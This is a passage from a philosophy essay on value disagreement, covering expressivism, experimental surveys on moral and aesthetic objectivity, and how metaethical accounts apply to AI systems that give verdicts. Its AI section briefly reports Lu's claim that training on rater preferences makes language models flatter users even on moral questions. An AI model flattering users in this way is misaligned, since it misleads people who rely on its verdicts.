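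The formula's result also depends on whose outlook it starts from. Suppose that Ana's improvements would lead her to see Ben as reasonable, but his would never lead him to see her that way. If the formula starts from Ana's outlook, it is indeterminate whether the ending is good, but if it starts from Ben's, it excludes her and "bad" is determinately correct. Gamester says that an expressivist could instead make correctness relative to a set of outlooks, and that he sets relativism aside partly for simplicity. Relativism would remove the conflict between the two results, but Ana would then have to say whose starting point she meant whenever she called a verdict correct.

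### How much would become indeterminate?

If reasonable people disagree fundamentally about abortion, euthanasia or the death penalty, then on the amended formula those questions have no determinate answers. Gamester replies that fundamental disagreement is probably less common than it looks. Two people disagree fundamentally only if it is impossible for them to reach agreement through changes that each would welcome, so the fact that they never change their minds isn't enough. He suspects that people who think it permissible to eat meat always lack some information, sensitivity or coherence. If he thought that a reasonable person could hold that view without such a defect, he would be less confident of his own. So in taking a stand on a question, he is committed to thinking that his disagreements with reasonable people about it aren't fundamental.

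He adds that if there are many fundamental disagreements, realists are in no better position, because they would have to say that many reasonable people are hopelessly cut off from the truth. He would rather say that the questions are indeterminate. The comparison with realism works, but neither description will comfort a campaigner who believes that the death penalty is an outrage.

Indeterminacy is easier to accept about the ending. If Ana becomes convinced that Ben is reasonable and that they disagree fundamentally, she can say that neither of them is determinately mistaken, which is close to what people ordinarily believe about matters of taste. Whether she may keep her verdict depends on what one should think about indeterminate questions, and Gamester leaves this open. If one should suspend judgement, both of them would improve by doing so, and their disagreement wasn't fundamental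 after all. If either verdict is permissible, she may go on judging the ending good and grant that Ben isn't determinately wrong. But he isn't determinately right either, so she still can't call his verdict correct.

### What Ana gains

Ana can now admit that her verdict on this particular ending may be incorrect, and not only that some verdict of hers may be, because *W*\* may favour the opposite verdict. She can also say what being incorrect would involve. This gives her the first strength of separability, except that she can't suppose, while she accepts the theory, that *W*\* itself favours a mistake.

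Ana doesn't gain the second strength, which would let her call a particular verdict correct while rejecting it. Gamester accepts that it is incoherent to think a judgement correct if one doesn't share it. Suppose a psychologist who has studied Ana and every outlook in *W*\* tells her that *W*\* favours "not good", and she believes him. She must then conclude that "not good" is determinately correct. Gamester also holds that it is determinately correct to judge that *p* only if it is determinately the case that *p*. So she must conclude that the ending isn't good, and give up her verdict.

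Ana's position is mixed on the third strength. She can state the formula without using any verdict about the ending, and the psychologist could work out where her standards lead even if he had no taste in fiction. But *W*\* depends on what Ana counts as an improvement and on whom her improvements would lead her to see as reasonable, so the formula is not independent of her outlook as a whole. If she had started with different standards for reading, the same formula might have made the opposite verdict correct.

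## Experiments on how people treat value disagreement, 2008–2023

Gamester finds it incoherent to call a judgement correct without sharing it, and Kölbel finds it odd in moral cases. Both rely on their own sense of how people talk. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and philosophers have tested what other people say, usually by describing two people who disagree and asking participants whether one must be wrong.

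### Moral disagreements

In a story that Shaun Nichols used in 2004, John says that it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says that it isn't. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, made each participant a party to the disagreement. They told her that someone else had denied a moral statement she accepted, and asked whether one of the two people had to be mistaken. They also asked whether the statement was a matter of fact or of opinion. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, by Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, explains that Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a single measure of how objective she took the statement to be.

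Goodwin and Darley's participants treated ethical statements as more objective than claims about taste or convention, and almost as objective as scientific claims. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, counts their study among those whose authors concluded that people take morality to be objective, but adds that the answers varied a good deal between people and between issues. The blog post *objectivism relativism and squatters* (2008) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same study, that most people don't think their moral judgements are objectively true except in stock cases such as gunfire, robbery and cheating. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the average score can be high even when many contested issues score low.

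Later work found influences that are harder to explain. In 2012 Goodwin and Darley reported that people gave more objectivist answers about wrongdoing than about good deeds, and more objectivist answers when they believed others shared their view. According to the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), people who scored higher on openness to experience more often said that neither party to a moral dispute had to be wrong. *Signaling intolerance* (Moss, 2025) adds social distance, controversy, and whether people are cooperating or competing. These influences seem to have no rational connection to whether an issue is objective, so some philosophers have concluded that ordinary judgements about objectivity are irrational. But participants may be answering a slightly different question, such as whether it would be reasonable or polite to tell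 the other person he is wrong, and consensus and social distance could sensibly affect that.

Small changes in a story can also affect participants' answers. In some experiments one party to the dispute is an alien, who participants may assume doesn't understand what he is judging. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action. With their changes to the design, most of the relativism disappeared and the rate of objectivist answers was high.

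These experiments don't show how many people would call both sides of a moral dispute correct. Someone who says that neither party has to be wrong may think that both are right, that neither is, or that the question has no definite answer, as Gamester allows. Only the first view would let Ana call Ben's verdict correct.

### Disagreements about beauty

Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain tested in 2012 whether ordinary people share Kant's view that a judgement of beauty demands everyone's agreement. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, describe how 60 French undergraduates read fifteen short stories about two people from different cultures who disagree. Some disputes were about facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, some about whether food tastes good, and some about the beauty of things such as the *Mona Lisa*. The students chose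 between four answers:

- One person is right and the other is wrong.
- Both are right.
- Both are wrong.
- Neither is right or wrong, it makes no sense to speak of correctness here, and everyone is entitled to an opinion.

Most students chose the first answer for facts and the last for food. They chose the last for beauty about as often as for food. To check whether people would care more about their own judgements, Cova and Pain asked another 20 people to describe something they found very beautiful and imagine someone denying that it was. Only 10 per cent said that one of the two would be right and the other wrong.

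Cova and colleagues put a similar question to 2,392 people in 19 countries, because a sample of eighty people from one district of Paris couldn't establish what common sense is. Each participant described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting a man who said that he didn't find it beautiful at all. Seven per cent answered that only one of them was correct, 41 per cent that both were correct, and 52 per cent that neither was correct because it made no sense to talk about correctness. "One is correct" was the least popular answer in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more on the other two answers. In East Asia 54 per cent said that both were correct, while in South America nearly 69 per cent said that neither was.

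The 41 per cent come close to saying what Ana wants to say, because they made their own judgement and called the opposing one correct. But the man in the story says only that he doesn't *find* the thing beautiful. If participants took him to be reporting his own response, they could call that report correct without conceding anything about whether the object is beautiful.

Cova and colleagues looked into this worry by asking 214 Americans about either a painting that one person finds beautiful and another doesn't, or a distant tower that one person thinks is round and another doesn't. Seventy per cent of those asked about the tower said that one person was correct and the other wasn't, compared with only 13 per cent of those asked about the painting. With another 103 people, they replaced "finds beautiful" with the statement "This painting is beautiful" and a flat denial, and the figure for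 the painting rose to 23 per cent. So the wording explains part of the result but not most of it. The tower result is also a reason for caution about the method, since nearly a third of people failed to give the obvious answer about a plain matter of fact.

These follow-ups also bear on Kölbel's judge view, on which Ben's verdict can be accurate even though what he judged is false. People who think this way should answer differently when asked about truth instead of correctness. But when Cova and colleagues asked whether one speaker had said something true and the other something false, the figures hardly changed, at 12 per cent with the original wording and 24 per cent with the direct one. Some people may have switched answers in each direction, but the results show no sign that people commonly draw Kölbel's distinction.

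The 52 per cent who said that neither they nor their opponent was correct had just called something very beautiful. The equivalence schema implies that they should have counted their own verdicts as correct. They may agree with Ayer that verdicts are not the kind of thing that can be correct, or they may use "correct" only for matters that somebody could check.

Philosophers of art have often argued for realism as the best explanation of why people treat judgements of beauty as correct or incorrect for everyone. Cova and colleagues reply that people don't treat them this way, so there is nothing for realism to explain. They don't claim to have shown that realism is false. They suggest that specialists in aesthetics may have mistaken their own views for common sense. But even among participants who had chosen to specialise in philosophy, only 17 per cent said that one person was correct and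 the other wasn't.

### Why Andow doesn't think this settles the matter

Andow (2021), in *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, suspected that the answer options exaggerated the result. A participant who thinks only that beauty differs somehow from shape or authorship has to avoid the answer "one is right and the other is not" to express that view, and the researchers then count her as denying that there is a single correct answer. Research on colour gave him reason to suspect this. In one study, 47 per cent of people chose an answer denying that there is a fact about whether a tomato is red. In another, which first let people comment on how colours appear and what colour words mean, 72 per cent agreed that there is an absolute fact about an object's colour.

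Andow adapted this second method for beauty. His participants, English speakers in Britain and the United States, first rated several statements about a disagreement in a story, such as that the two people might mean different things by "beautiful". They then rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that the object really is either beautiful or not, whatever the people in the story think. They also answered Cova and Pain's question.

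| The disagreement | People | "One is right" | "Neither is right or wrong" | Agree that there is a fact | Disagree that there is a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two cultures | 142 | 1% | 89% | 17% | 69% |
| Within one culture | 112 | 0% | 88% | 19% | 69% |
| Between John yesterday and John today | 123 | 1% | 91% | 20% | 63% |
| Between John now and John one second later | 61 | 7% | 84% | 41% | 46% |

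Among the people in the top row, 99 per cent reject a single correct answer on Cova and Pain's question, but only 69 per cent do on Andow's. The difference is real, though it helps realists less than it may seem to, because only 17 per cent agreed with Andow's statement and the others who didn't reject it chose the midpoint. Disagreeing with the statement isn't quite the same as being a relativist, either. An intuitionist of Wright's kind could refuse to assert that the object is either beautiful or not, for reasons that have nothing to do with cultures or tastes.

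People didn't think there was a fact of the matter even when the two judges shared a culture, as they should have if they thought correctness depended on culture. They also didn't think there was one when John disagreed only with his own judgement from the day before, as they should have if they thought correctness depended on the individual. Their answers changed only when John thought a car ugly, closed his eyes for a second, and then thought it beautiful, and even then they were split.

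Andow also asked directly whether people can be mistaken about beauty. In one study, 136 people answered six yes-or-no questions about paintings and buildings, such as whether a painting could seem more beautiful than it really is. On average, they said yes to 4.6 of these, and to 5.0 of six similar questions about what a meal contains. In a stricter version, John sees a car in perfect conditions, his eyesight is fine, and his taste in cars is very predictable. Between 77 and 92 per cent of those asked about the car's beauty, depending on the question, still said he could be mistaken.

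In the study with the one-second change of mind, 84 per cent of people said that neither of John's judgements was right or wrong, and 85 per cent said it was possible that he was wrong before he closed his eyes, so at least two-thirds said both. This is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of correctness makes no sense for such judgements. Andow tentatively suggests that people think of correctness as relative to very specific circumstances of judgement, narrower than a culture or even a person. That would fit the figures, but it rests mainly on 61 people, and he acknowledges that the answers may have changed because this story was about a car and the earlier ones were about an unnamed "object". It seems at least as likely that people reject "right or wrong" when it sounds like blame, and accept that someone could be wrong when they take the question to cover any possibility, however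 remote.

Andow concludes that his results offer "very little comfort for the realist", because most people still don't think that disputes about beauty have a single correct answer. But the results also count against inferring from the earlier surveys that people think judgements of beauty can't be correct at all. Most people seem willing to accept the first strength of separability, on which a judge may be mistaken. However, they accepted it about John, while Egan's objection concerns what someone can think about her own stable verdicts. John's predictable taste resembles stability, but nobody told participants whether he would keep his verdict after every improvement he might welcome.

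### Calling something wrong without disapproving of it

Researchers have also studied which sentences sound contradictory. Expressivists such as Blackburn hold that calling murder wrong expresses disapproval the way calling grass green expresses a belief. Mark Schroeder named this the parity thesis, and expressivists use it to answer the charge of subjectivism.

Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, argued that the thesis makes a false prediction. G. E. Moore had noticed that "Grass is green, but I don't believe it" sounds incoherent, while "Grass is green, but she doesn't believe it" sounds fine. The usual explanation is that the speaker commits herself to a belief by making the assertion and then denies that she has it. Woods argued that the following three claims can't all be true:

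1. Moral assertions express attitudes such as disapproval in exactly the way that other assertions express beliefs.
2. If an assertion expresses a state of mind, it sounds incoherent to add that one isn't in that state.
3. "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" doesn't sound incoherent in that way.

He rejects the first, saying that we wouldn't trust the speaker with our children but we do understand her. He also shows that denying an attitude can produce the right kind of incoherence, as when someone shouts "Boo Yankees!" and adds that she has no negative attitude towards the Yankees. He suggests that the sentence about murder still sounds slightly odd to some people because most people who call murder wrong disapprove of it, so listeners assume that this speaker does too.

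An expressivist could reply that the speaker is only reporting what her society calls wrong. Woods answers that "delicious" can also report someone else's taste, yet "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds incoherent unless the speaker signals that she means it that way. In his reply, also called *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, Teemu Toppinen was inclined to accept that the sentences about murder and belief differ. But he objected that in one of Woods's variants, a person who says she isn't "against" murder may mean only that she isn't against it all things considered, and so may still have some attitude against it. Woods, in *Expressivism Worth the Name*, insisted that "wrong" isn't ambiguous, so its moral and non-moral uses must be fairly similar.

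If Woods is right, Ana could call Ben's verdict on eating meat correct without sharing his disapproval, and the expressivist version of the argument against her would fail. The five-line argument would be unaffected, because it depends on what she judges, not how she feels. Woods himself finds "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" strongly incoherent.

### Testing Woods's sentences

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested whether other people share Woods's intuitions about which sentences sound wrong. In each of four studies, English speakers recruited online read sixteen sentences and said whether each made sense. The sentences mentioned murder, volunteering, eating meat or simply "what she did", so that strong opinions about murder wouldn't decide the result. Half were about the speaker ("but I don't…") and half about someone else ("but Ann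 doesn't…"). If a sentence sounds wrong only when it is about the speaker, the problem must come from the speaker's act of saying it, because the same combination of facts is acceptable when it is about Ann.

A preliminary study compared "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" with the same sentence about murder being "common". Both were much less acceptable in the first person, and the researchers found no significant difference between "wrong" and "common" in this respect. They then used the sentence with "wrong" and "think" as their standard of comparison for sentences about disapproval:

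| | Words added to the sentences | People recruited | People analysed | Estimated acceptance of "I don't disapprove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | None | 80 | 48 | 54% |
| Study 2 | "under any circumstance" | 100 | 53 | 18% |
| Study 3 | "that's my opinion" | 60 | 54 | 15% |

The last column gives the chance that a typical participant would say such a sentence made sense, calculated from the published regression coefficients. In Study 1 this chance was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, and in the other two studies it was clearly below 50%. In all three studies, people accepted sentences about the speaker's disapproval less often than the same sentences about someone else's, but the gap was smaller than for sentences with "think".

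The additions tested two ways a speaker might make sense of Woods's sentence. Adding "under any circumstance", which rules out the reading that murder is usually but not always wrong, didn't reliably widen the gap between "I" and "Ann". The gap did widen with "that's my opinion", which rules out the reading that the speaker is reporting what other people call wrong. So some people who accept Woods's sentence probably hear it as a report of someone else's morality, as expressivists suppose in their reply.

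The results give some support to both sides. Woods predicted a difference between disapproval and belief, and the researchers found one. But he also thought the sentences about disapproval were broadly acceptable, and most people reject them once the speaker makes clear that the opinion is her own. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén therefore say their results don't decide whether the parity thesis is true, because it may require only that both kinds of sentence sound bad, or it may require that they sound equally bad.

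Their method may also have enlarged the difference. They excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person sentences with "think", or rejected more than half of the third-person ones, which removed 32 of the 80 people in Study 1. This guaranteed a strong contrast for "think" among the remaining participants, but not for "disapprove". A fairer comparison would use unrelated sentences to identify inattentive participants. The results also cover only the word "wrong", and may not apply to judgements about the ending of a story.

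### The test that is missing

None of these experiments asks people directly whether they can reject a verdict and call it correct. Cova and colleagues came nearest, but they didn't ask participants whether they still held their own verdict after saying that both people were correct. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tested whether a speaker can deny her own attitude, and didn't ask her about anyone else's judgement. A direct test could use a story like the one Ana and Ben read:

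1. Participants read the story and say whether the ending is good or bad.
2. They learn that another reader, who was just as careful, has flatly given the opposite verdict.
3. They say whether he is sincere, whether he is reasonable, and whether his verdict fits his own standards.
4. They say whether his verdict is correct, and whether what he said about the ending is true.
5. They give their own verdict again.

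The third step lets participants be generous to the other reader without using the word "correct". The researcher should look for participants who call his verdict correct in the fourth step and repeat their own in the fifth. If they also say that what he said is false, they are talking as Kölbel's judge view predicts. If they say that it is true, the researcher should ask whether the two verdicts contradict each other, because on the built-in view they don't. Asking whether the readers disagree wouldn't be enough. *It's common sense* (Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer 2023) defends the view that people can disagree without differing in belief, and participants may use the word that way. The researcher should also run the test with a moral question and with a question about the shape of a tower, to find out how many people would call any opponent correct just to be agreeable.

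Even if many people went through all five steps as Ana would like, they might still be contradicting themselves. Andow's participants said that John's judgement was neither right nor wrong and also that it might be wrong, and a combination of answers can be popular without being consistent. The researcher would therefore need to show participants the five-line argument, with their own verdict in place of Ana's, and ask which line they reject. Someone who rejects the second line, and can say what "correct" means if not that the ending is as it was judged to be, would have a position to defend. Someone who withdraws her remark about the other reader would be treating it as a mistake, or as a courtesy she never meant literally.

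## Applying the accounts to artificial judges, 2016–2026

If Ana gives the story to a language model, gets back "The ending is bad", and replies that the model is right too, she probably isn't saying so out of politeness. What her remark can mean depends on what the model has done. The five-line argument starts from the premise that Ben judges the ending bad. If a model takes his place, the premise that it judges the ending bad needs a defence. I'll call an AI system an artificial judge if people treat its outputs as value verdicts, whether or not it has attitudes of its own.

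### Detecting values or predicting verdicts

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argued that what engineers can expect from a machine that makes moral judgements depends on their metaethics. A realist can hope for a "moral microscope" that detects moral facts people miss. It might, for example, be free of scope insensitivity, the human tendency to feel less for each victim as their number grows. An antirealist thinks there are no independent moral facts to detect, so she can only try to reproduce how people judge. Frank and Klincewicz compare her machine to a weather model, which takes in conditions and predicts what will follow. A realist could build this machine too, because human psychology produces moral judgements whether or not they track any facts.

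If the output is a forecast that most careful readers will call the ending bad, Ana can call the forecast correct and still judge the ending good, because she is agreeing with a claim about readers. If the output is meant as a judgement of the ending itself, she can't call it correct without giving up her own verdict.

A moral microscope would also be hard to check. Frank and Klincewicz point out that we could test its answers only by how well they fit our other values, principles and cases. If an answer contradicted one of Ana's firmest verdicts, she would have only her other verdicts to help her decide whether she or the instrument was wrong.

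Engineers must also decide whether a moral judgement requires a motive. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who really judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it. On their view, psychopaths who can tell right from wrong but don't care make moral judgements only in inverted commas, and so would a machine without motives. Externalists think these psychopaths make ordinary moral judgements but are indifferent to them. A machine that meets the externalist standard is much easier to build because it doesn't need motives, and nobody knows what motivation would be for an AI.

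Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the least demanding way to build an artificial moral judge combines antirealism, externalism and the view that moral judgements are beliefs, since programs already handle sentences but not desires. The theory that fits best is fictionalism, on which our moral judgements are systematically mistaken but worth making for practical reasons. Designers who accept fictionalism would therefore regard their artificial judge's moral verdicts as mistaken, like everyone else's. Frank and Klincewicz admit that being easy to build can't make up for getting morality wrong.

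### When a machine's ethics would be its own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when a machine's moral outputs would belong to the machine and not to the people who made it. He requires three capacities:

- **Moral reasoning.** The system can work out which principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that others supply.
- **Moral intentionality.** It intends to do what is right because its own principles call for it.
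- **Moral reflection.** It examines its own framework and revises it on finding inconsistencies.

Lu defines all three by what a system can do, and leaves open whether the system must be conscious. He draws an analogy with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited its speed and the rules people had written for it. AlphaGo later found moves in Go that professionals went on to study and adopt, and many people said it understood the game. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a machine with its own ethics when doing so becomes the best way to explain what it does.

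He then sorts the questions that would arise into four domains. People can ask about the nature of human ethics, the traditional subject of metaethics, or about the nature of an AI's ethics. An AI with its own ethics could ask the same two questions. Ana's question about the model's verdict belongs to the human view of AI ethics, and the model's question about her verdict would belong to the AI's view of human ethics. The five-line argument applies in both directions, as it did with Ben.

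Lu says that current language models have none of the three capacities. He thinks they can't reason morally because they produce apparent judgements by predicting the next token, or piece of text, and can't derive principles for themselves. The point about prediction is weak by his own standards, because he credits AlphaGo with insight into Go even though it picks whichever move it calculates will most increase its chance of winning. Queloz (2025) notes in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that what developers train a model to do reveals little about how it learns to do it. A model might predict text better by tracking which continuations are consistent with what came before.

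The outside origin of a model's principles doesn't settle the matter either. Ben may have learned his rule about skipped scenes from a teacher, but it is still his rule. Lu could answer that Ben can question the rule and drop it, so the important issue is whether a language model can do the same.

The published evidence on models' normative reasoning is mixed. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested had trouble with negation and were often inconsistent in basic inferences, such as the step from "you must" to "you may". This supports Lu, though newer models may do better. The same tests found that the subject matter of an argument affected the models' answers, but people have similar biases, and nobody concludes from them that people can't reason. In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral and political philosopher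 argues that models show remarkable skill at normative reasoning "of a certain kind", because they decide sensibly which requests to answer and which to deflect for millions of users. Lu would reply that a model can do this by applying its developer's rules.

Most of the research doesn't test the capacities Lu has in mind. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations mainly check whether a model matches human judgements about ready-made scenarios. A model could pass by having learned what people usually say, and might fail if it had derived unusual principles of its own. A more informative test would be to show a system that two of its verdicts conflict, and then see whether it revises the principle behind them and applies the new one to fresh cases without prompting. Lu may be right about current models,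 but he is more confident in his denial than this evidence allows.

### One output and four standards

For a relationalist, Ana can't ask whether the output is correct until she has a standard in mind. A language model offers at least four candidates, and it is easy to invent a case in which they disagree about the sentence "The ending is bad":

| Whose standard | What it asks of an ending | Verdict on this ending | The output "bad" |
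|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | It should answer the story's main question | Bad | Correct |
| The raters' | It should move the reader | Good | Mistaken |
| The user's (Ana's) | It should show restraint | Good | Mistaken |
| The system's own | It should not skip the hardest scene | Bad | Correct |

The developer's standard and the system's agree here only by luck. If another story skipped its hardest scene but answered its main question in a letter on the last page, its ending would be good by the developer's standard and bad by the system's. A developer who checked only the first story would wrongly conclude that the system had learned the guide.

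All four standards have some basis in how people build these systems or propose to build them. Lu regards the ethics of current AI as an extension of its designers' ethics, because engineers decide which values a product should follow. Raters influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They rank the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first to score well with the second. For the user's standard, *Know thyself, improve thyself* proposes advisors trained on what a person has written, which would infer her values and make them explicit. The system's own standard is the one that would matter if Lu's conditions were met.

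The raters' standard is less clear than the table suggests. Raters choose the answer they prefer, and a rater may prefer a friendly answer to one she thinks is right. Lu blames training on these choices for models that flatter their users, even on moral issues. So a high score may show that people like hearing the ending praised, rather than that they judge it good. The user's standard is also unclear, because an advisor trained on everything Ana has written might judge the story as she would have at twenty, when she loved sentimental novels.

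A purpose sometimes makes one of these standards the norm. If a magazine bought the system to apply its house rules, the developer's guide settles whether the system is working properly. Sparks observes in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a good chess move is one that makes winning more likely, if the players are trying to win. But Ana asked whether the ending was good. She can accept that the output follows the guide exactly and still think the guide is wrong about endings.

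Sparks makes this point against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, learned by watching what people do. People have sometimes collectively preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. If a machine learned those preferences perfectly, we could tell whether an action satisfied them, but whether the action was good would still be an open question. Likewise, no row of the table settles whether the ending is good. Saying that the raters' standard is the right one for endings is itself a value judgement about endings, and Ben could reject it for the same reasons that he rejects Ana's verdict.

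A relationalist may say that no single norm is needed, because Ana can report that the output is correct by two standards and mistaken by two, and everyone can agree with her. But an editor still has to decide whether to print the story. Lu similarly argues that when human and machine standards lead to different decisions, an AI would need a further rule, such as giving priority to human consent or minimising harm, and that relativism can't justify that rule to someone who rejects it.

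The choice among versions of relativism matters too. If correctness depends on the standard of whoever judges, Ana has to know whether the judge is the company, the raters or the machine. If it depends on the standard of whoever assesses the verdict, she uses her own and calls the output mistaken without having to know which of them is the judge.

Lu has another objection, about systems that far surpass people in moral ability. He thinks relativists excuse foreign verdicts because they would probably have reached the same verdicts if they had grown up with the same assumptions. Nobody can imagine growing up as such a machine, so the excuse fails. This may embarrass a relativist who wants to be tolerant, but it doesn't affect Harman's and Kölbel's arguments, because we can know that a judgement is correct relative to a standpoint without being able to imagine occupying that standpoint.

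### Whether a system without attitudes can give a verdict

Non-factualists must first settle a different question, whether anything in the system functions as an attitude. Suppose nothing does, and the system wrote "The ending is bad" because that was a likely continuation of the conversation. The sentence has no connection with which stories the system recommends or how it rewrites them. Then the system doesn't disapprove of the ending, and for an expressivist it hasn't given a verdict.

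Ana can still disagree with the sentence. If a printer's error had produced the same words, she could say "That's false" and mean that the ending isn't bad. Someone who shares Ben's view could say "That's true" and express his own disapproval. But neither of them can call the system's judgement correct, because "correct" applies to acts of judging and the system hasn't judged anything. The first line of the argument therefore fails, but Ana still can't say what she wanted to. There is no opposing verdict for her to call correct, and she must still deny that the ending is bad.

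Lu doubts that non-factualism, which he calls non-cognitivism, could explain the verdicts of a machine with its own ethics, because a machine might reason and intend without emotions, attitudes or desires to express. He considers treating the machine's sentences as commands, so that "Genocide is wrong" would mean "Do not commit genocide". But the theories that say this also hold that the speaker's state of mind is what makes a sentence a command, so they face the same problem. He thinks cognitivism in its usual form does no better, because a machine may not have beliefs in the human sense either.

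His own framework suggests an answer for the expressivist. He describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to a course of action for a moral reason, and he thinks an AI could have one without feeling anything. Gibbard's later theory is built around plans and requires little more than such a state. Emotivism may not apply to an unfeeling machine, but an expressivist who follows Gibbard can treat a machine that plans much as she treats Ben.

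One sentence from a system would not be enough to show that it had such a plan. Suppose it also selects stories for a magazine and edits drafts. It turns down stories that skip the hardest scene, writes the missing scene into drafts, and keeps doing both when its instructions change in unrelated ways. Its use of "bad" would then be part of a pattern that guides what it does. If it called such endings bad in conversation but kept choosing them for the magazine, Ana would have less reason to think the word expressed anything. We might call a person who did that insincere or weak-willed, but with a machine the simpler explanation could be that developers had trained it separately for the two tasks.

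Sparks would ask for more than a consistent pattern, because he thinks moral judgement requires the ability to step back from one's own goals and evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can, but it can't evaluate whether that reward is worth pursuing. Sparks thinks a system trained to predict human verdicts also lacks this ability, though he sees no reason to think a machine could never have it. His requirement may be too strict for verdicts in general, since a child can sincerely call a story bad before she can question why she cares about stories.

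On an expressivist account, if a system has attitudes that guide what it does, Ana sides with it when she calls its verdict correct, just as she would side with Ben by calling his verdict correct.

### Whose improvements count

A system with attitudes may also have an outlook, and Ana can then ask whether its verdict would survive improvements to that outlook, as Blackburn asked about his own opinions. But developers can change a system's outlook far more thoroughly than anyone can change Ben's. If they retrain it on modern fiction until it stops condemning open endings, they have improved it by their own standards but may have damaged it by the standards it had before.

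Lu wouldn't count the retraining as reflection, because outside feedback changed the outputs and the system didn't revise its framework for itself. Gamester's formula also excludes the retraining, unless it would have been an improvement by the standards of the system's old outlook.

However, developers could also train a system's views about what counts as an improvement. A system trained to count every proposed change as an improvement could end up with almost any verdicts, while one trained to count none would immediately have stable verdicts. The guarantee against stable error that Egan objected to is even harder to accept for a machine that is stable only because its developers made it so.

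Ana will judge the language model by her own standards, as she judges Ben. Some of the qualities Blackburn admired are easy to check. The model was trained on far more text than Ana could ever read, and she can test its coherence by giving it similar stories. It is less clear what maturity would mean for something that has never lost or waited for anyone. Gibbard's requirement of a normal mental constitution would let Ana dismiss the model before reading any of its output. That seems too hasty, since the model might identify a repetition on the last page that she had missed.

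On Gamester's amended formula, it is indeterminate whether the ending is good if Ana would come to see the system as reasonable and they disagree fundamentally. If the formula covers only outlooks that somebody actually has, it has the odd consequence that a company could make a settled question indeterminate by building one reasonable system that disagrees. An expressivist could avoid this by including every possible outlook that Ana would come to see as reasonable, but many more questions might then have no determinate answer.

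### Trusting the system and disagreeing with it

Ana can say of the system, as she could of Ben, "It is probably right where we differ." To have grounds for saying so, she needs a record of its successes. She can't compile one by marking each verdict against what she thinks at the time, because she would then mark the system wrong every time they differ.

She could count how often she later comes to agree with the system. Suppose they disagreed about the endings of thirty stories, and when she reread the stories a month later, she agreed with the system about twenty-one. This is evidence that the system tends to be right when they disagree, provided that her second readings are better than her first and that its arguments didn't simply wear her down.

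Now they differ over a thirty-first ending. Unless she can say what makes this one unusual, she should think there is about a 70 per cent chance that the system is right about it. Only one of the two verdicts can be right, so she can be no more than 30 per cent confident of her own. She could say "It is probably right about this, and the ending is good" without strictly contradicting herself, but she would be asserting something she thinks is probably false. If she says "It is right about this, and I judge otherwise", she commits herself to a contradiction, unless she accepts a relationalist view that allows it.

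Even a small advantage in accuracy has a large effect on cases of disagreement. Suppose that Ana is right about 80 per cent of endings and the system about 90 per cent, that they make their mistakes independently, and that each verdict is simply "good" or "not good". When they differ, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69

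If they tend to go wrong about the same stories, the figure is higher still, because their shared mistakes never show up as disagreements.

So the more Ana trusts the system, the harder it is for her to keep a verdict that conflicts with the system's. She may adopt its verdict, suspend her own, or find a reason to think this case is an exception. If Kant was right about beauty, she may lose confidence and reread the story, but she may not call the ending bad just because the system does. Moral questions are harder to put off. If she thinks the system is probably right that eating meat is wrong, then even if she suspends judgement, she still has to decide whether to eat meat.

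Lu notices that this pressure is greatest for those who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, a system with moral abilities beyond any person's is more likely to find them, so trusting it would seem reasonable. He worries that people might then rely on a machine whose goals are alien to them and whose reasoning they can't follow. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) discusses a smaller danger that arises much sooner, the risk that people who take moral advice from machines will lose skill in judging for themselves. Ana's record depended on thirty careful rereadings. If she stops rereading because the record was good, she will have no way to notice when the system gets worse.

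### Whether truths about value form a system

Queloz gives a more general reason for caution. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei suggested that a model trained on incomplete and partly false text could still come to represent the world accurately because true things are all connected in a "relatively simple web".

If a grid of nine squares contains exactly one x, which isn't in the first row, the third row or the right-hand square of the middle row, anyone who knows this can work out that the x isn't in the third column. A model could similarly use connections like these to fill gaps in its training data and to reject a falsehood that clashed with everything else. Queloz thinks that current models do this only to a limited extent, and he asks whether it could work for value at all.

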